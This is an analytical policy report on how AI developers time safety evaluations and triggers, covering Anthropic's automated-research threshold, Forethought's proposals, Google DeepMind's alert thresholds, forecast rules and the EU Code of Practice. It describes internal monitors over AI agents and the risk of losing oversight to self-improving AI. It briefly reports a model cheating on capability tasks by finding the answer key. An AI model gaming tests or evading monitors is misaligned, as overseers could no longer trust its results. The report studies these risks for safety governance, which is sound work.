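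| Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration | A single boost that then levels off doesn't count |

In a footnote, Anthropic defines double the rate as two normal years of progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At double the rate, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year ($9 \times 9 = 81$), and at $r$ times the normal rate it would rise by a factor of $9^r$. Anthropic adds that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

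In this example, if computing power still grew only threefold because it depends on money and chips, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Algorithms would have to improve by a factor of $81/3 = 27$, or $3^3$, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had a simpler test, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. The later wording concerns the company's overall pace rather than what a single model can do, and it replaces the fixed baseline with one that rises if progress speeds up for reasons other than AI.

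The new baseline makes the threshold harder to reach. As a rough guide, on Epoch AI's general index, a threshold of double the rate for non-reasoning models would be 12 points a year, which the current rate of about 14 already exceeds. A threshold of double the current rate would be 28 points a year.

Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI contributes a great deal but the overall pace stays level or falls because other sources of progress are slowing down. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing speed, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

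The decision makes sense for the other buffers, which depend on how fast models improve, but less so for oversight. If AI took over most of the research while the overall pace of progress stayed the same, staff could lose track of how the company builds its models even though the doubling condition was never met.

### Forethought's earlier alarm

Forethought proposed its own threshold in March 2025, in what it called a rough research note. Forethought considers AI very dangerous if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2023. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability normally halves every year, at triple speed it would halve every four months, falling by a factor of $2^3 = 8$ in a year from better training algorithms alone. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, though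 the starting point would be a far more capable model. Scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning would also improve three times as fast.

This is closer to Anthropic's threshold than it appears, since tripling the rate of software progress doubles the overall pace in Anthropic's example. But Forethought wants companies to pause earlier, once the rate of software progress has doubled, unless strong protective measures are already in place. With Anthropic's figures, doubling it gives a yearly gain of $3 \times 9 = 27$, or 1.5 times the normal overall pace.

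Forethought's proposed threshold is met when a company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is a plausible cause. Forethought chose the long window so that a brief lucky streak would not trigger it. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. Companies would measure their progress every two months.

A sudden acceleration could go straight past the warning level, so Forethought also wants companies to test whether AI can do research tasks on its own. It suggests, for example, that a model unable to do five of ten such tasks could not speed up progress significantly. If a model passed, the company would pause while a few employees used it in a controlled trial.

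### Progress during the confirmation

If Anthropic's pace of progress suddenly doubled and the company took six months to confirm it, effective compute would already have risen ninefold, as much as in a normal year. Taking another three months to build safeguards would bring the total to 27-fold, compared with about fivefold in nine months at the normal pace. At the doubled pace, Forethought's 18-month window would contain three normal years of progress.

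Six months is a realistic time to allow for detecting that the pace of AI progress has doubled. On a capability index that normally rises 14 points a year, a doubled pace adds only 3.5 points in three months, which is hard to distinguish from the uncertainty in one model's score. After six months the difference is 7 points. A company that tests several models in the meantime could be confident of the change somewhat sooner.

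*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its planned stock market listing. On 26 October 2026, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic also measures automation directly, which could give earlier notice because the research comes before the models it produces. Its R&D Automation Index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research at this level rose from under 1 percent in February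 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at or above AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

The index does not translate simply into a rate of progress. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. Doubling the pace in this way would require Claude to take over half the work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up tasks that people still lead, or smaller, if research has to wait for computing power.

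The ratings are uncertain. Anthropic based them on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

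### Whether the pace has doubled

The case against acceleration rests mainly on public evidence, such as the steady rise of Epoch AI's index and Ramez Naam's analysis of OpenAI's slow gains on real tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz expects very fast progress, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he grants that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

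METR's figure of 1.9 times the earlier pace also covers models that Anthropic had not released, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7.

Both sides could be right, since Naam's data come from OpenAI and METR's from Anthropic. Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI in early 2026, so its pace could rise without the whole industry speeding up.

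METR is also unsure of its estimate. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Allowing for such problems, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

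AI's share of the speedup matters because, under version 3.4, Anthropic also compares the pace with what it would expect without significant AI help. If AI caused 80 percent of the 0.9 increase over the normal pace, the pace without it would have been about 1.2 times normal, and AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. At that share, the total pace would have to be about 2.7 times normal for AI to have doubled it, which is close to the top of METR's statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On the central estimates, Anthropic had come close to its threshold without observably crossing it.

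People with access to much of the same evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought from reading its report that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July, one week after the latest definition took effect, had crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed it.

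Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that figures in the private version imply a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, but people are likely to argue about it when the trigger is an exact number.

Outsiders cannot settle the argument because of Anthropic's redactions. In a reply to METR that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He has a point, but this also means Anthropic has to withhold the best evidence for its own alarm.

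In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", even though there was no agreement on the exact rate of progress (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

### The threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that it based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the system card for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the company's expected pace can meet the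 threshold even if no existing model does.

It is less clear what Anthropic must now do. The policy's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, but not a pause. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications. When version 3.0 came out, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, which describes this threshold well.

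The policy's promises to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold. Anthropic's determination was about models it expects, so it may be able to say that it doesn't have such a model yet. The promises also cover models it will "imminently" develop, but the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or when they will arrive. Even then, a delay would depend on what competitors have or are doing.

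### Safeguards that should already be in place

A workshop of 20 experts from several countries had considered what companies should do before this point. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, set out the results as four safeguards for two stages of automation:

| Stage | Safeguards due by then |
|---|---|
| AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering | Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains, tests and secures its models; tools detect agents that seriously misuse computing power |
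| AI agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic abilities | The company promptly tells its government about new catastrophic risks; its security stops people and AI systems from stealing critical software |

A company reaches the earlier stage when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic has probably reached this stage. If AI made its staff only three times as productive, a quarter of the multiple they report, giving up AI would reduce their output by two-thirds.

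The later stage requires agents that could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the compute of leading training runs and help from only a handful of people. Clymer and colleagues proposed no measurement for this stage because they doubted anyone could confidently predict whether self-improvement would continue for more than a year. They were also unsure whether this stage would ever be reached.

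Anthropic has some of the tools for detecting misbehaviour. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it ran. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it, but at this volume Anthropic can hardly avoid relying on it.

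Computing power for safety is also limited. Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was 12 percent. Forethought had suggested that a company at this stage use more than twice as much inference compute for aligning AI as for improving its capabilities, though this was its least certain recommendation. The measures differ, and some safety research needs little compute, but the gap is very large.

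Clymer and colleagues call their stages "communication tools, not triggers for action" and urge developers to start preparing immediately, because most safety practices take more than two years to get ready. If AI progress doubled in speed, those two years would bring as much progress as four years at the normal pace.

### Whether the trigger warns early

A company that waits to measure a doubling in the pace of progress can confirm it only after it has happened. Anthropic avoided this by letting an expected doubling count, and it used that rule in its November determination. The determination still came late, because the observed pace had probably almost doubled by then and much of the planned response was unfinished. It also rests on forecasts that the public can't examine.

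A warning set at a lower level would have given more notice. On Anthropic's example figures, Forethought's warning level is an overall pace of 1.5 times normal. The Opus 5.5 system card reported that pace in the autumn, and the private figures for July probably exceeded it. A warning at that level could have come between six weeks and four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. That might be enough time to improve monitoring, but it is much too short for safeguards that take two years.

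A developer can also use a measured change of pace to reschedule its other tests, without waiting for any threshold. Forethought proposes a speed limit, in which a company works out how fast it can safely improve its models with its current procedures and promises not to go faster, except to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less careful rival. Anthropic's old rule required testing at every fourfold rise in effective compute, so tests became more frequent as progress sped up. They would be about 7.6 months apart at ninefold growth a year and 3.8 months apart at 81-fold growth. Anthropic's Risk Reports come every three to six months however fast its models improve, so if progress doubles in speed, the six months between reports can cover a year of progress at the normal pace.

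## Forecasts and leading indicators as triggers

Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare its automated-research threshold met. A company can also use forecasts more modestly, to decide when to start building safeguards for future models. Google DeepMind's policy partly does this by setting alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, and the company's test reports since August 2025 show what happened when models reached the alert thresholds.

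### How Google DeepMind sets its alerts

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design the tests to leave an adequate safety buffer between rounds. Its compute interval was wider than Anthropic's (fourfold) and OpenAI's (twofold). If an ability can emerge over a fivefold rise, as SaferAI feared, it could go from absent to fully developed between two of DeepMind's compute checkpoints.

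Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains neither number. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The company now fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside Google. After each round of post-training on a later version, it runs a less intensive check that draws on the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.

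Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each has an alert threshold, which can be based on test scores, expert judgment and other evidence. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

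That assumption is a forecast with no stated probability. It holds only if capabilities grow less between tests than the buffer allows. Google DeepMind published assessments of three leading models in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, about three months apart. If capabilities double every four months, the alert would have to be set at about 60 percent of the critical level to cover the three months between tests, and at about 35 percent to leave another three months for building safeguards. The company says it sets alerts "marginally earlier" than critical levels, which suggests a smaller gap.

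The gap should also widen when progress speeds up. Google DeepMind says it "may" test more often or adjust its alerts if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate, but it doesn't say how it would measure the rate or how far it would move an alert.

If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the company's response plan may include updating the threshold. This is sometimes right, since an oversensitive alert is of little use. But it also lets the people who would have to act on an alert decide that it was triggered too early.

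Otherwise, an alert leads to a response plan built mostly around safeguards. Google DeepMind may still wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. OpenAI had the same difficulty with Astra, when it had a threshold but no standard for meeting it. An alert helps only if the company uses the time before the critical level to decide which safeguards to build.

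Version 3.1 also adds Tracked Capability Levels, at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. The company applies proportionate safeguards at these levels, so it has a reason to act even if the critical level is years away. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight, but none covers hacking. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed the new levels but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

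### What happened after the alerts

| Model and date of report | Hacking | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | At alert threshold | At alert threshold, critical level not ruled out |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | At alert threshold | Below alert threshold, under a new definition |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | At alert threshold | Below alert threshold |
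| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | May be approaching critical level | May be approaching critical level for biology |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the hacking alert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that by 1 August 2025 the company had added safeguards and was testing more often. More than 14 months later, in a safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the critical level. At AISI's rate for hacking, the time horizon of leading models doubles about three times in 14 months. The alert therefore gave much more notice than "marginally earlier" implies, and more than OpenAI had between High and Critical.

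In August, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard hacking challenges behind the alert, and in November Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That left little room to measure further improvement. By then the company had added 13 harder challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. With only the old set, Google DeepMind would have had the same problem as OpenAI had with its tests for High.

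In August 2025, Deep Think reached the weapons alert, but the company could not yet tell whether the model had also reached the critical level. It released the model with extra safeguards against dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and limits on abusive accounts. Further analysis showed that the model had not reached the critical level.

In September, Google DeepMind changed its definition of the critical level. The old definition concerned significant help with scientific protocols that would substantially increase a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one concerns the additional harm expected if low- or medium-resourced actors use the model in particular scenarios. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests. Its score on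 a test of troubleshooting virology experiments was not significantly different from theirs.

Google DeepMind says the new version of the test is better calibrated to real-world harm. That is plausible, because answering laboratory questions is only part of making a weapon. But one model triggered the alert in August, and a model at least as good at biology did not trigger it in November. The company keeps the details of the scenarios secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check whether it corrected a mistake or made the test less sensitive.

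The false alarm did little harm and was probably useful. Google DeepMind kept safeguards in this area even while its models were below the alert threshold. When it could no longer rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level for biology, it could build on more than a year of experience running them.

Outsiders have less information about automated research. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where a score of 1 matches a human reference solution, the three earlier models in the table averaged 0.96, 1.04 and 1.27. Google DeepMind reported that 1.27 was below the alert threshold but did not give the threshold. If it had, outsiders could have extended the trend to estimate when a model would trigger the alert.

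### Waiting to notice a jump

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, graded twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent in the part of the study that covers thresholds, the lowest of any part.

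Because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly, the study recommends that companies include safety margins in their thresholds and specify safeguards in advance. It also criticises phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" where a company has to take significant action. Four months later, Google DeepMind published version 3.1, which uses "may" in the sentence about adjusting to faster progress.

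A more basic objection to testing more often only after noticing a jump is that a company notices jumps mainly by testing. Suppose it tests every three months and has a buffer of 0.75 doublings, enough if the horizon doubles every four months. If the pace doubles the day after a test, the horizon grows by 1.5 doublings before the next one, so the company learns that it should have tested sooner only after growth has reached twice the buffer. It would do better to set the interval for the fastest pace it considers plausible, and lengthen it only after several tests show slower growth.

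Google's lighter checks after post-training reduce this problem, since they can catch a jump in capability between full assessments. But they rely partly on general benchmarks, which could miss a jump in hacking ability like Claude Mythos Preview's. Google DeepMind again says only that it "may" add light versions of its hacking and weapons tests to these checks.

The study graded what companies have written, which can differ from what they do. Google DeepMind's text is vague, but the company tested more often after the hacking alert and acted on the weapons alert before it had a final answer. Outsiders can credit the company for those decisions even if they can't predict its next one.

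### Scores, indicators and forecasts

A company that wants to start early has a choice of three designs:

| Design | What starts the preparation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert score | A lower score on a test of the dangerous ability | A model solves a set share of hard hacking challenges |
| Leading indicator | A level of some other measure that usually rises first | The time horizon for software tasks reaches 4 hours |
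| Forecast rule | A set chance of crossing the threshold within the lead time | Forecasters put the chance at 10 percent or more |

An alert score is the easiest to apply, because a model either reaches it or doesn't. But the score depends on an assumption about the pace of progress, so somebody has to revise it when the pace changes. It also needs a test that weaker models can partly pass.

A leading indicator is useful when an ability can't be tested directly, or when the direct test takes months, as laboratory trials do. It relies on two abilities improving together, which they may not do. Gemini 3 Pro improved at LAB-Bench but not significantly at virology troubleshooting, although both tests concern laboratory biology, so an alarm based on one would have behaved differently from an alarm based on the other.

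A forecast rule can use all of this evidence, as well as plans for larger training runs that tests of current models don't reflect. It adjusts automatically to the pace of progress, because faster progress moves the predicted date for crossing the threshold earlier. Its weakness is that forecasters can be wrong or have a reason to bias their estimates.

### A forecast rule worked through

Let $\tau$ be the date on which a model crosses the capability threshold, $t$ today's date and $L$ the lead time. The rule is to start preparing when

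$$P(\tau \leq t + L) \geq p^*$$

where $p^*$ is a probability that the company sets in advance.

Suppose the best model has an 80 percent time horizon of 3.1 hours and the threshold is 8 hours. The distance is

$$\log_2 \frac{8}{3.1} \approx 1.4 \text{ doublings}$$

If a model would cross the threshold in 5.7 months at a doubling time of 4.2 months, the same model would take 9.6 months to cross the same threshold at a doubling time of seven months. If the safeguards take six months to build, a company that believes the faster estimate is already slightly late and has to start now, while one that believes the slower estimate can wait more than three months.

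A company doesn't have to pick one estimate. Say it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the doubling time is shorter than 4.2 months and a 10 percent chance that it is longer than seven, with a lognormal distribution in between. The middle estimate is then 5.4 months, and the chance of crossing within six months is about 14 percent. The starting date depends on $p^*$:

| Probability that starts the preparation | When to start | Chance that the safeguards are late |
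|---|---|---|
| 10% | About a week ago | 10% |
| 20% | In about a week | 20% |
| 50% | In about six weeks | 50% |
| 90% | In three and a half months | 90% |

The last column follows from the rule. If the forecast is well calibrated, a company that starts when there is a 10 percent chance of crossing within the lead time will be late 10 percent of the time. A company that waits until that chance exceeds 50 percent will be late at least half the time.

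Raising $p^*$ from 10 to 20 percent delays the start by only about two weeks, so the exact value matters much less than how often the company reviews the forecast. Suppose it sets $p^*$ at 20 percent and reviews the forecast every three months. Today's forecast is 14 percent, so it waits. If it starts work on the safeguards at the next review, they will be ready nine months from now, and there is an 83 percent chance that a model crosses the threshold before then.

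The rule therefore has to include the time until the next review, $R$:

$$P(\tau \leq t + R + L) \geq p^*$$

With this correction, the company starts today for every probability in the table except 90 percent. It could also review the forecast every month, which costs little once the forecasters are in place. The correction serves the same purpose as the checkpoint interval in the buffer inequality, but it's easier to overlook because updating a forecast seems much quicker than running a test.

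### How good the forecasts have been

Using forecasts as triggers assumes that events given a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time. The forecasting record gives some reason to doubt this, and most of the well-known errors have been underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind because they can delay a trigger.

Extending a trend has worked fairly well for some benchmarks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods by testing them on past results from 38 models. They then used a two-step method that predicts a model's general rating from its release date, and its score on agent tasks from that rating. They predicted that at the start of 2026, agents with simple scaffolds would score 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best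 agents would score 87 percent. They thought the forecast might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from inference compute.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81 percent in November 2025, according to Anthropic. The forecast for the best agents was slightly too high, but good for a prediction made almost a year ahead. But the two forecasts were 33 points apart, and a company with a trigger at 70 percent would have expected to reach it under only one of them. The company would have needed to know in advance how much effort people would put into scaffolds to choose between them.

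Forecasts based on trends in time horizons did worse. METR's original paper estimated a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. On the paper's trend of doubling every seven months, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of about three hours. On the faster trend that METR thought might have begun in 2024, it would have had a horizon of about seven hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 12 hours. That estimate has wide error bars, but a company that had planned with the seven-month trend would not have expected a 12-hour model until the spring of 2027.

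People asked to name a date have made larger errors. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The typical AI expert said 2030, and the typical superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on other forecasting questions, said 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

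The institute's work on biology is closer to the dangers that companies' safety commitments address. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it asked specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with superforecasters, when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected this after 2030. Tests then indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done it in April 2025. The specialists thought this ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent.

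A company that needed a year or two to prepare and relied on that panel would have seen little reason to start in early 2025. Its own tests would have shown the ability within months. This is strong evidence against letting a forecast replace an alert score. A rule under which either one can trigger preparation would also have been late, but by much less.

These cases probably exaggerate how bad forecasters are, since people write more about surprising failures than about successes. Forecasters also improve when they get quick feedback, which questions about 2030 don't provide. But Cotra's predictions for 2026 and AISI's first estimate of the doubling time for hacking also proved too slow within months. Until forecasters have a better record, a company should treat a forecast of 10 percent as somewhat higher.

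### When the indicator stops working

A forecast also can't be more reliable than the measurement it starts from. By mid-2026, several leading models had time horizons above 16 hours, where METR's task suite is unreliable.

METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At four months per doubling, the scoring decision alone shifts the estimate by at least a year and a half of progress.

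A company might have a threshold of 40 hours and a lead time of six months. If the model is at 11 hours, it is 1.9 doublings, or more than seven months, short of the threshold, and the company can wait a few weeks. If the model is at 71 hours, it has already crossed the threshold. No choice of $p^*$ helps, because the forecasters would disagree about where the model is today.

If a model finds the answer key, counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability, because it hasn't shown that it can do the task. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have solved the task if it had been unable to cheat. For a safety trigger, the cautious choice is to count such attempts as successes until someone reruns the tasks with the loophole closed. The cheating also deserves a separate investigation, since a model that gets around the rules of a test may get around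 other rules.

The 80 percent horizon remains useful as an indicator for longer because it is several times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, with a ratio of about five in METR's original paper. If that ratio still holds, the 3.1 hours in the worked example corresponds to a 50 percent horizon of about 16 hours, which is at the edge of what METR can measure, and the 8-hour threshold corresponds to about 40 hours. The company could use METR's suite to decide when to start preparing, but it would struggle to confirm that a model had crossed the threshold.

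A company can predict when a test will become unreliable. If that happens at a time horizon of 16 hours and horizons double every four months, a company whose model is at 4 hours has about eight months to build a harder test. Google DeepMind had harder hacking challenges ready before Gemini 3 Pro came close to solving all the old ones, but OpenAI found that ExploitBench was too easy for Astra from the start. New tests, like other safeguards, take time to prepare, and long tasks take especially long because someone has to pay experts to spend days on each one.

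### False alarms and late ones

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a harmful release. They also write that an overly strict test can restrict useful models for no reason, and people may then distrust it when a real danger appears.

The two costs determine the right probability. Let $K_f$ be the cost of preparing when it wasn't yet necessary and $K_l$ the cost of being late. Starting is the better choice when the expected cost of waiting, $p K_l$, exceeds the expected cost of starting, $(1-p) K_f$, which gives

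$$p^* = \frac{K_f}{K_f + K_l}$$

If being late is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should start at a probability of 10 percent, or at 1 percent if being late is 99 times as bad.

For most preparation, a false alarm seems to do much less harm than a late warning. A company that builds classifiers or improves its security six months early spends some money sooner than necessary, and it can usually still use what it built. Google's experience with the weapons alert is consistent with this. A company that prepares too late has to pause a finished model while rivals sell theirs or, if nobody notices in time, releases it without the safeguards.

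For a pause, however, $K_f$ can be months of lost revenue and research, so a 10 percent chance of crossing a threshold would be a poor reason to stop training. This suggests attaching several actions to the same forecast, with less disruptive ones at low probabilities and more disruptive ones at high probabilities. A company could assign staff and design the safeguards at 5 percent, build and test them at 10 percent, and restrict the model at 50 percent or when it reaches an alert score.

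The loss of trust that Gekker and colleagues describe is harder to estimate. If a company announced every quarter that catastrophe might be near and nothing happened, its engineers would stop listening. It would help to present the trigger as a reason to begin work, with a stated 90 percent chance that there is still time, because people would then be less likely to see it as a mistake if no catastrophe followed.

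### What a workable rule would specify

Gekker and colleagues want thresholds to be convenient to measure and closely tied to the threat, and they want experts to be able to agree on whether a model has passed one. Any dispute should happen during the threshold's design, because a dispute over a finished result is much more damaging.

A forecast rule can't fully meet that standard, since experts will rarely agree on a probability. But a company can agree beforehand on whose probability counts and how to combine several. For hacking, a rule might look like this:

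| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The 80 percent horizon on hacking tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt and cheated attempts counted both ways |
| Forecaster | Company staff and an outside panel, with the higher probability deciding |
| Probability | At least 10 percent that a model crosses 8 hours before the next review plus six months |
| Action | Start building a listed set of safeguards within two weeks, and tell the government |
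| Review date | Every month, and whenever a new model finishes training |

Each part removes a way for the company to avoid acting. If the company doesn't commit to an indicator in advance, it can switch to a test on which its model looks weaker. If it relies only on its own staff, the forecast comes from people whose product depends on the answer. Taking the higher of two probabilities will cause more false alarms, but these do little harm, and when the panels have been wrong, they have mostly predicted dates that were too late.

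The outside panel needs access to unpublished test results and training plans, or it will be forecasting from old models. If a company doesn't want to share these, it could ask a few people to sign confidentiality agreements, as it already does with outside testers, and publish only the probability. It should also publish the forecasts after their dates have passed, so that others can score them and adjust for forecasters who are consistently late.

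The rule also needs a provision in case the indicator fails, and the simplest is to treat the threshold as crossed if the company can no longer measure how far a model is from it. Google DeepMind already does something similar when it cannot rule out that a model is at a critical level, and Anthropic did so in 2025. The provision gives the company a reason to pay for harder tests early, because otherwise it has to pay for the safeguards.

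Of the items on this list, version 3.1 of Google's framework has indicators and a kind of action, the response plan, but it has no probability and names no forecaster. Google DeepMind promises to review the framework at least once a year, and a horizon that doubles every 4.2 months grows about sevenfold in that time. It has published four editions in 23 months, which is more often than it promised. The company also has the test results it would need to start forecasting, and the EU's code of practice for AI models already calls for developers to estimate when they will reach their next risk level. Turning such an estimate into a trigger would mostly require a promise to act on it.

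## Evaluation timing in law: the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to estimate when their models will become more dangerous, and in some cases to act on the estimate. The Code specifies more about when to run safety tests than the laws of California, New York and Illinois do. But most deadlines in all four apply to documents, and a company can revise a document every year without testing its models more often.

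### Who must follow the EU rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act, but can show compliance in other ways.

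The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that enforcement was to begin a year later. From August 2026, the Commission could demand information from a developer, require access to a model, or recall it.

### Tests during development

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on severe risks. A developer must do a full risk assessment, at a minimum, before it puts a model on the EU market. Throughout the model's life, including development, the developer must also run lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses. The Code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or "affordances", such as the tools a model can use.

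A trigger tied to training compute would work like Anthropic's old fourfold rule. One tied to inference compute could catch a model that becomes more capable because users let it work longer. The developer must justify its choice of trigger in the safety framework it gives the Commission's AI Office, but the Code sets no maximum interval between the lighter tests.

If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must reduce them before it continues to develop, sell or use the model. When judging whether they are acceptable, it must include a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for tests that don't bring out the model's full ability. The Code therefore requires an allowance for $G$, the gains after release, but doesn't specify how large that allowance should be.

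### Estimates of the next risk tier

The Code's "systemic risk tiers" are a form of capability threshold. They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. For each risk with tiers, the developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. It must also outline the safeguards that each tier would require.

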